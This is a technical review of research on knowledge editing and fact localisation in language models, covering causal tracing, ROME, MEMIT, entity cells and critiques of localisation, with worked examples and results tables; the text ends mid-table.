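# Whether factual knowledge in language models can be separated from the narratives around it

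## What it would mean to separate a fact from its narrative

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model acquires facts in training, as it learns to predict an enormous body of writing. Afterwards, it will continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore worked on *knowledge editing*, changing a trained model so that it states a chosen new fact, without retraining it from scratch.

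Language models seldom state a fact alone. They add reasons, consequences and details, and they write as a guidebook, a novelist or a witness might. Someone editing a model wants to change one statement, have everything that depends on it change to match, and leave the rest as it was. Someone auditing a model wants to know what it represents as true, whatever role it is playing. These are different ways of separating a fact from its narrative, and a model could allow one without the other.

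### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Most of this research uses models with a few dozen layers. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector. The *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron, a small two-step network) then processes each vector separately.

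Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, set out. Leaving out some scaling, one layer does this at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Every component reads from it and adds to it, so researchers can in principle split a prediction into the contributions of individual components. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

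Attention only looks backwards, so when the model processes the word "Tower", it cannot yet use the later words that show the sentence needs a city. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of retrieval before complicating it. In that account, early attention layers gather the pieces of the name into its last token, and MLP layers then load various attributes of the tower into the vector at that position. Later still, the vector at the end of the prompt extracts the one attribute needed to complete "in the city of". This is why people often say that MLP layers store facts.

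A model's *weights* are numbers set during training that determine how it processes any text. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they make up the residual stream. Any information about the Eiffel Tower that persists between conversations must be in the weights. When the model processes a sentence about the tower, its activations show how it represents the tower in that sentence.

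### Probes, patching, steering and edits

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations. To look for truth, they might record the activations on a thousand statements, label each statement true or false, and fit a classifier. If it then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. But later layers may never use that information, and the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in the sample, such as the frequency of certain words. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones indicates how much the activations contributed, rather than the probe's capacity to memorise.

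To find which activations cause a model to give an answer, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose one run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and a second processes "The Colosseum is in the city of". If copying a single vector from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector carried something that determines the answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a variant in which they garbled the subject's name with random noise, then restored the original activations one at a time. They scored each activation by how much restoring it raised the probability of the right answer. If garbling cut the probability of "Paris" to 5% and restoring one vector raised it to 40%, that vector would score 35 points. A high score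 shows that a component matters on the prompts tried, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since models often perform the same function in more than one place.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations, or replaces some of them, while the model runs, without changing its weights. A common method takes the average activations on texts that show some trait, subtracts the average on texts that lack it, and adds a multiple of the difference at a chosen layer. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which steering made a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything, although no fact about the bridge had changed. Steering shows that a model's behavior can be controlled, and it gives some evidence that the chosen direction has a causal role. But Barez and colleagues caution that one intervention may alter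 several things at once and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

A *weight edit* changes the model itself, so the new behaviour persists into every later conversation. The method of Meng and colleagues, for example, makes a small calculated change to one MLP layer. An editor can also tell the model in the prompt that the tower is in Rome, which lasts only as long as the prompt does. A successful weight edit shows that the editor can control an answer, but it doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may work by intervening at a step the computation has to pass through, wherever the knowledge is stored.

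All of this except prompting requires access to a model's activations or weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with roughly 2 to 70 billion weights. The results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Researchers who study model editing usually define a *fact* as a statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The *narrative* is what surrounds the fact in text, and it has two parts. The *elaboration* is the reasons, consequences and details that a model adds to the fact. The *frame* is the role, speaker or kind of text through which the model states the fact, such as a report, a short story or one side of a debate.

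In the standard example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their project's web page shows the edited model treating the tower as Roman in response to a prompt about travel from Berlin, and suggesting sights in Rome when asked what is nearby. Neither response was written into the edit. Some of the model's other claims about the tower should also change, some should stay the same, and a few are hard to judge.

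| What the model says before the edit | What it should say afterwards |
|---|---|
| The tower is in France | Italy |
| A visitor from Berlin needs to get to Paris | Rome |
| The Louvre is among the sights nearby | Sights in Rome instead |
| The tower is 330 metres tall | No change |
| Workers completed it in 1889 | No change |
| The Louvre is in Paris | No change |
| It went up for the 1889 exhibition in Paris | Unclear |
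| The park beneath it, the Champ de Mars, is in Paris | Unclear |

The exhibition is hard to reconcile with a tower in Rome. Paris held it to mark the centenary of the storming of the Bastille, and the tower was its most famous structure. Perhaps Rome held the exhibition instead, though the Bastille was not part of Rome's history. Perhaps the French built the tower in Paris and somebody moved it. Or perhaps the tower is an Italian monument with an unrelated history that happens to date from the same year. Each version is coherent, and the edit gives no reason to choose one over the others.

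Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. They add that edits come without context. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would want to know who said so and what had happened to the tower, but an editing method typically gets only a sentence and a replacement for its last word. Any test of whether the narrative has changed to fit the edited fact therefore depends on someone's decision about what should change.

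Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, made that decision explicitly. They asked edited models to write two separate articles, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely related to it, which for the tower is the Champ de Mars. Each prompt listed details that the article had to include, such as the city, the country and nearby landmarks. The edit succeeds if the first article places the tower in Rome and the second does not contradict this, if other known facts change as little as possible, and if neither article contradicts itself or the other. By that standard, the park can presumably stay in Paris as long as the tower is no longer there. The rule is sensible and conservative, since it keeps the edited world as close as possible to the real one.

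Another difficulty is that an edit doesn't specify the frame it is meant for. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might appear in an encyclopedia, in a novel about an alternative Europe, or as a lie told by a character. Hase and colleagues consider the possibility that a language model has no beliefs of its own and instead simulates the many writers whose text it learned from. An edit might then change what the model says when simulating one speaker but not another. They note that training a model to give truthful, consistent answers pushes it towards a single view of the world, but how far is unknown.

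In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) looked inside a model for the distinction between a fact and its elaboration, which is clear enough in principle. They made the Paris-to-Rome edit in Gemma-2-2B, an open model of about two billion parameters. Before and after the edit, they compared the model's internal *features*, which are patterns of activation that tend to go with a recognisable topic. Features for Rome appeared, as expected, but so did features for Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and the rival popes of Rome and Avignon. Features for the French Revolution and French port cities disappeared.

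This may mean that the edit also changed the history the model connects with the fact, or only that "Rome" often appears near "Caesar" in text. A Caesar feature can become active without any change in what the model would write about who built the tower. The feature readings may also be unreliable, because Friedman and Song used a tool trained on the unedited model. After this edit, the tool scored only 0.49 out of a perfect 1 on a measure of how well it stands in for the model's own MLP layers.

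### Four senses of "separable"

A fact might have its own place in the network. If so, an identifiable set of components would produce "Paris" as the Eiffel Tower's city but have little to do with the tower's height or the Louvre's location. Patching is the natural way to test this.

A fact might allow *selective change*, meaning that an editor can alter it without changing unrelated facts. Meng and colleagues call this specificity. For example, a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not place every other tourist attraction there too. Edits can fail this test. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong that examines the Meng method, repeats an example from another project in which a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

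*Carry-through* means that when the fact changes, its consequences and reasons change to match. This counts as a kind of separability, even though the narrative moves with the fact, because an editor needs it to handle a fact as a unit. If the model outputs "Rome" but still directs visitors to Paris, the edit has detached a sentence from its narrative and left most of the old knowledge in place. Meng and colleagues test for part of this as generalisation, which covers new wordings and contexts such as the trip from Berlin. Reasons, such as why anyone built the tower, are a harder test.

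Finally, a model might represent the truth of a fact *independently of the frame*. Its activations would mark "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as true both in a guidebook and while the model was writing a novel that puts the tower in Rome. To test this, researchers can train a probe on plain statements and apply it to the same statements inside fiction or role-play.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The LessWrong post has a simple demonstration, mostly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. As long as the prompt contained "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote as if the tower were in Rome. When the prompt started from Rome and left out the tower's name, the model wrote about the Colosseum. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there. The edit would have failed on carry-through even if it had preserved every unrelated fact and so passed on selective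 change. The trials were few and informal, so they prove that the two results can differ but can't establish how often they do.

A fact can also pass the test of place or the test of selective change without passing the other. A fact spread over many layers has no place of its own, but an editor might still change it cleanly at a step that all those layers feed into. Conversely, a compact set of components might hold the tower's city together with its country and its architect, so that nobody could change one without the others. Carry-through makes selective change harder. An edit that only replaces one word in one sentence leaves every other fact alone but carries nothing through, while an edit strong enough to change the directions and the nearby sights is more likely to affect the Louvre too. A model might also pass these three tests in encyclopedic answers but fail the test of frame by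 putting the tower back in Paris when a user asks for a love story set beneath it.

The research contains four views on this question. The first is that facts are stored in identifiable places in a model and can be changed one at a time. The second disagrees, holding that a fact changes only together with the facts that depend on it. The third is that models have an internal signal for truth that is separate from their output. The fourth is that what a model represents as true depends on the role it is playing.

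## The view that facts are stored in identifiable places and can be changed one at a time

The case for this view starts with the MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory. The layer has two matrices. Each row of the first is a *key*, and the matching row of the second is its *value*. When a vector x arrives, the layer compares it with every key and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match:

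MLP output = f(x · key 1) × value 1 + f(x · key 2) × value 2 + …

Here f is a simple function that turns negative matches into zero. Researchers also call a key together with its value a *neuron*.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva, Schuster and colleagues picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and looked up the 25 pieces of training text that matched each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value scored highest was the next word in its key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained.

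These findings do not show that each fact is stored in a single memory. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. Still, the account gave researchers a specific target, a vector that identifies a subject and retrieves what the model has learned about it. Researchers continue to use this account, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

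### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, who made the Paris-to-Rome edit, first tried to find where a model retrieves a fact. Their method, *causal tracing*, is the variant of activation patching that uses random noise. It compares three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researchers record every activation. They used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completed correctly. It gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%.
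2. In the corrupted run, with noise added to the subject's name before the first layer, the average fell to 8.5%.
3. In the restored runs, the noise stays, but they copy back one clean vector at a time, for every token and layer, and let the model compute the rest.

Restoring a vector helped at two sites. One was the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject's name, well before the end. Restoring the best single vector at that token brought the average back to 19.5%, recovering more than half of what the noise had removed. This figure slightly overstates the effect because it uses the best layer for each prompt. At a fixed layer, the average peaked at 15.0%, around layer 15 of 48.

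The vector at that site contains everything that earlier layers have added, so restoring it doesn't show which component mattered. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP layers alone. Restoring one layer's output made almost no difference, but restoring ten neighbouring layers together raised the average to 15.0%, with the peak around layer 17. They then froze the MLP layers at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector from a low layer now had much less effect, while restoring one from a higher layer still worked. The MLP layers in between must have been essential, presumably because they turn a vector that identifies the tower into one that carries its properties.

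The proposed place for facts is the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, showed a similar pattern. This place is a region of the network rather than a separate address for each fact, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The decisive token is also not always the subject's last one. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, it was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title and had recalled nothing about her in particular.

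### Recall in three stages

Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it reaches the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) followed it through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking parts of the computation on about 1,200 factual prompts per model. Their results are the main evidence for the usual three-stage account of how models recall facts.

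The first stage is *enrichment*. At the last token of "Iron Man", the words ranked highest for the vector in a late layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-ranked words for such a vector also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention there.

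Next, information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt. Blocking that token's attention to the words outside the subject's name, such as "is in the city of", cut the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. The third stage, *extraction*, also works mainly through attention. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject cut the probability by up to 60%, with the effect appearing in later layers than when the relation was blocked. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the final position had the answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

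This mostly supports the idea that facts are stored in identifiable places, but enrichment loads many attributes of the subject at once. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, among the words that the subject's vector favoured. Attention layers also seem to store some facts, which a search limited to the middle MLP layers would miss. Each attention layer consists of parallel units called *heads*, and the weights of a single head already linked part of the subject's name to the answer in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

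### The ROME update

If a middle MLP layer maps a subject to its properties, an editor should be able to write a new entry into it. The method of Meng and colleagues, *Rank-One Model Editing* or ROME, does this by changing the layer's second matrix, W. It treats the whole matrix as one store, an idea that Kohonen and Anderson each published in 1972, instead of as thousands of separate memories. A key is now the full list of neuron activations that enters W, and a value is the vector that comes out. The edit needs three ingredients:

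- **k**, the key, identifies the subject. The researchers run the model on 20 short random openings followed by "Eiffel Tower", record the activations that enter W at the name's last token, and average them.
- **v**, the value, carries the new fact. They search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the tower remains a tower.
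- **C** summarises the keys already in use. If the columns of a matrix K are the old keys, then C = KKᵀ. Nobody knows which keys training actually stored, so the researchers estimate C, up to a scale that cancels out, from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text.

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best fit to the old keys K and their values V, in the sense that it minimises the total squared error of WK − V. Such a matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while sending k exactly to v. Adding that condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector L, gives

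W′C = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this means

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then determines L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output, and the denominator is a single number. The update is "rank-one" because it can only change outputs along one direction, L, by varying amounts.

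A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so that the old keys use the first direction more heavily. The editor wants k = (1, 1) to produce v = (0, 2). Then:

C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

v − Wk = (−1, 1)

L = (−0.8, 0.8)

W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [0.2, 1.8]]

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (0, 2), as intended. But it also sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), a shift of about 0.28, and (0, 1) to (−0.8, 1.8), a shift of about 1.13. The first shift is only a quarter as large because C limits changes in the direction most common among the old keys. In general, the output for another key q shifts by L multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, and it stays the same only if that product is zero. The Louvre's key probably overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so an edit to the tower will disturb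 the Louvre at least slightly. Only testing can show whether the disturbance is large enough to change an answer.

For that test, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, each with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other sights in Paris. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For the neighbours, the old answer should stay ahead. These are their results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J, each starting from the original model:

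| Method | New answer ahead, original wording | New answer ahead, rewordings | Old answer ahead, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Further training changed the answers for nearly all the neighbours as well as the subject. The cap protected the neighbours, but the change then carried over less well to rewordings. Only ROME did well on both neighbours and rewordings. The scoring is lenient because it compares only two possible answers. The new answer's average lead also fell from 99 percentage points in the original wording to 74 in rewordings. Even so, this is good evidence for selective change.

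The edits also worked best roughly where causal tracing had located the facts, at the subject's last token in the middle layers. When Meng and colleagues instead changed the attention weights near the end of the computation, the model learned the edited sentence but failed on rewordings. They interpreted this as a difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that edits can also succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, so the match between tracing and editing is looser than it first appeared.

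### What the edited models wrote

CounterFact mostly scores single words, so Meng and colleagues also had edited models write freely to see how the surrounding details changed. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-J completed "You can get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower by" with advice to take a high-speed train from Berlin's main station to "Rome Centrale", a journey of about 5 hours and 50 minutes. Asked to continue "The Eiffel Tower is right across from", it named the Vatican, put the Colosseum a few blocks away, and added a street cart selling gelato. The model took these details from its existing associations with Rome and attached them to the tower.

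This was the first sign that a single edit can also change the details a model adds around a fact. The details are inaccurate (Rome's main station is called Termini, and the train takes far longer than six hours), but the errors are about a trip to Rome and don't involve Paris.

Other edits had similar effects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote in one passage that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and in another that he had invented the first vaccine. Its account of the physicist Robert Millikan's field didn't change. After Liberty Island's location was changed to Scotland, GPT-2 XL placed the island near Loch Lomond, and GPT-J placed it near Edinburgh Castle.

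After an edit credited Microsoft with the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edit had brought in so many associations with Microsoft that the model no longer treated Sonic Drift 2 as a game, despite the penalty meant to prevent this. Another edit made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, but GPT-J contradicted it by writing that his parents were from Frankfurt and that he was born and raised in Hanover.

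Meng and colleagues chose these samples, so the samples can't show how often elaboration follows. The edit's failure on prompts that leave out the tower's name is easier to explain, because the key comes from that name. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement the other way round, so changing both takes two edits. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts about 50 edited facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the text from capped further training when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

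### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference in the objective is that ROME insists on an exact match between the new key and its value, while MEMIT minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, the change to W is

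RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the grounds that smaller changes are safer. It starts at the lowest of these layers, makes a share of the remaining change there, and recomputes the activations before moving to the next layer.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J at once. The model then answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the rewordings correctly, while its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, small disturbances like those in the worked example evidently added up, and the model answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

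Side effects on neighbouring facts also accumulate under MEMIT when the edits come one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores for neighbouring facts declined continuously as GPT-J received successive single edits with either MEMIT or ROME, although the model lost far fewer of the earlier edits with MEMIT than with ROME.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) addresses this with a *null-space projection*. Before adding a change D to W, the method multiplies D by a matrix P that sends every protected key to zero. For a protected key q, the edited layer gives

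(W + DP)q = Wq + D(Pq) = Wq

so its output stays exactly as it was. ROME and MEMIT only make disturbances to old keys costly, whereas the projection rules them out for the keys it covers. Keys from real text rarely leave any direction completely unused, so in practice such a method has to treat nearly unused directions as free, and the protection is approximate.

The two-dimensional example illustrates the trade-offs. The second row shows MEMIT's formula applied in a single layer, and the third shows an exact edit made after a projection that protects (1, 0).

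| Rule | New matrix | Output for k = (1, 1) | Shift of (1, 0) | Shift of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | [[0.8, −0.8], [0.2, 1.8]] | (0, 2) | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| MEMIT's formula | [[0.89, −0.44], [0.11, 1.44]] | (0.44, 1.56) | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Exact edit with projection | [[1, −1], [0, 2]] | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.41 |

MEMIT's formula disturbs both old keys less than ROME does, but it moves the new key only five ninths of the way to its target. The projection leaves (1, 0) untouched and puts the whole change in the other direction, where (0, 1) moves further than before. A real MLP layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room to keep edits from interfering with each other.

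### Entity cells

The strongest recent evidence that facts are stored in identifiable places comes from individual neurons. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain has "grandmother cells", single neurons that respond to one person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the equivalent in language models, which they call *entity cells*, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities. For each entity, they picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name, compared with its usual activity on 399 general prompts.

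In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, 99% of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. The search covered all layers, so the method didn't force this result, which fits the evidence that enrichment depends on early MLP layers. The method found the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of Barack Obama's name, and the same neuron for Paris in several scripts, so these neurons can't simply be responding to one string of letters.

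To test whether the cells matter, Yona and colleagues then multiplied a cell's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the Obama cell's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test of selective forgetting. However, a negative factor reverses the neuron's usual output rather than just switching it off. The test therefore shows that the cell can block access to an entity, which is slightly weaker than showing that the model needs the cell.

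The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X a vector averaged over many entities. Then they activated the cell for a particular entity, such as Obama, at that position. Across 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right cell produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time. Activating the wrong entity's cell did so 1.8% of the time, the same as using the averaged vector alone. Activating one neuron worked for 41 of 79 entities, and activating five worked for 42.

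"Correct" here means only that the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Yona and colleagues also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result optimistic. Neither choice comes close to explaining the gap of more than 60 points between the right cell and the wrong one.

A bigger limitation is that the effects were weaker in other model families:

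| Model | Cells that passed the forgetting test, of 200 | Of those, entities recalled by injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the other families, the top cells were also generally deeper and spread over more layers. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so the cells survive ordinary further training. Perhaps Qwen2.5 is unusual in storing each entity in a single cell, or perhaps other models spread an entity over groups of cells, which a search for single cells would miss.

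Even in Qwen2.5, neurons do not match entities perfectly. Yona and colleagues' list assigns one neuron to both Japan and the Empire of Japan, another to Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third to Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Some neurons seem to respond to a shared name or a group of related things.

An entity cell gives access to an entity rather than to a single fact about it. Suppressing the Obama cell makes the model worse at recalling facts about him in general, so nobody could use it to change only his wife's name. In a single exploratory case, Yona and colleagues tried to make that change by searching for a vector to add at the cell's layer, while penalising any drift in six other facts about Obama. This closely resembles how ROME finds v. ROME's key also stands for the subject, and the particular fact is just one part of the value that the key retrieves. A second edit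 to the Eiffel Tower in the same layer, say to its architect, would use almost the same key, so its value would have to include the new architect, the new city and everything else that the layer supplies about the tower.

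## Whether a fact has one place in the network

Research since 2023 suggests that most facts don't have a single place in a language model's network, though some narrower claims about localisation survive. Much of the early case for localisation relied on inferring where a fact was stored from the effect of an edit. For example, if changing one MLP layer made a model say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, researchers would infer that this layer had held the tower's location. The later research tested such inferences more directly.

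### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

Meng and colleagues had shown that causal tracing and editing favour similar layers on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and computed two numbers for each fact at each of nine layers:

- The *tracing effect* is the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLP layers around that layer, five at a time.
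- The *rewrite score* measures how well a ROME edit at that layer worked. It is the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where the fact is stored, so rewrite scores should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

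ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for methods whose results varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. A fact's traced location was of almost no use even in the version that erased the fact instead of replacing it.

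The main problem with the inference is that scores are high even for facts that tracing places in other layers. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 replaced nearly all of them. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

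They still think tracing is informative, but it shows where information is while a model processes a prompt, not where an editor can best intervene.

Tracing also locates the same fact at different layers depending on the wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring editing methods, tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This is only one fact, but if it were stored in one place, rephrasing the sentence shouldn't shift its location by eight layers.

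### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed a much more exact location, arguing that each fact typically depends on two to five MLP neurons, which they named *knowledge neurons*. To find them, they scaled each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the fact.

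In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, they found one neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search picked out the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

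When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" became less likely, as expected. So did "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. The neuron apparently tracked which words occur together as well as the grammatical rule. Switching off such neurons also had a limited effect, reversing the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammatical cases. For facts, an earlier evaluation had found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the dataset.

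ROME changed answers far more reliably, but the changes were sometimes tied to particular words. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model's answer for whom to see about a toothache changed to a lawyer, but its answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

That goes further than the grammar experiment can support, since a network could keep both facts and grammar in small groups of neurons. The experiment does show that a few high-scoring neurons aren't evidence of a store specifically for facts. The low success rates suggest that much of the decision happens elsewhere. Both critiques are now part of the subject's history. They relied on models from 2023 or earlier, and they exposed weak inferences without explaining how a model retrieves a fact.

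### Several routes to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues used two kinds of activation patching to study which layers have to process a subject's name before a model can retrieve the answer. In one of their examples, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

*Locking* stops any further processing of the name after a chosen layer. The researchers copy the vectors for "Angela Merkel" from that layer into every later one, while the rest of the prompt runs as usual. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is where the name has had enough processing.

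*Isolating* tests a chosen list of layers. The researchers first run the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". In the test run, Merkel's vectors pass only through the layers on the list, and each layer's output goes straight to the next one on the list. The skipped layers receive the activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

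The researchers build the list by skipping as many layers as they can at each step. For Merkel, locking shows that nothing after layer 9 is necessary. A jump from the starting vectors to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 produces "German", so layer 4 goes on the list. The longest successful jump from there is to layer 8. The finished list is a *minimal path*, meaning that the model needs every layer on it.

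They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified. This often turned up a second path through deeper layers. They ran the whole procedure on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
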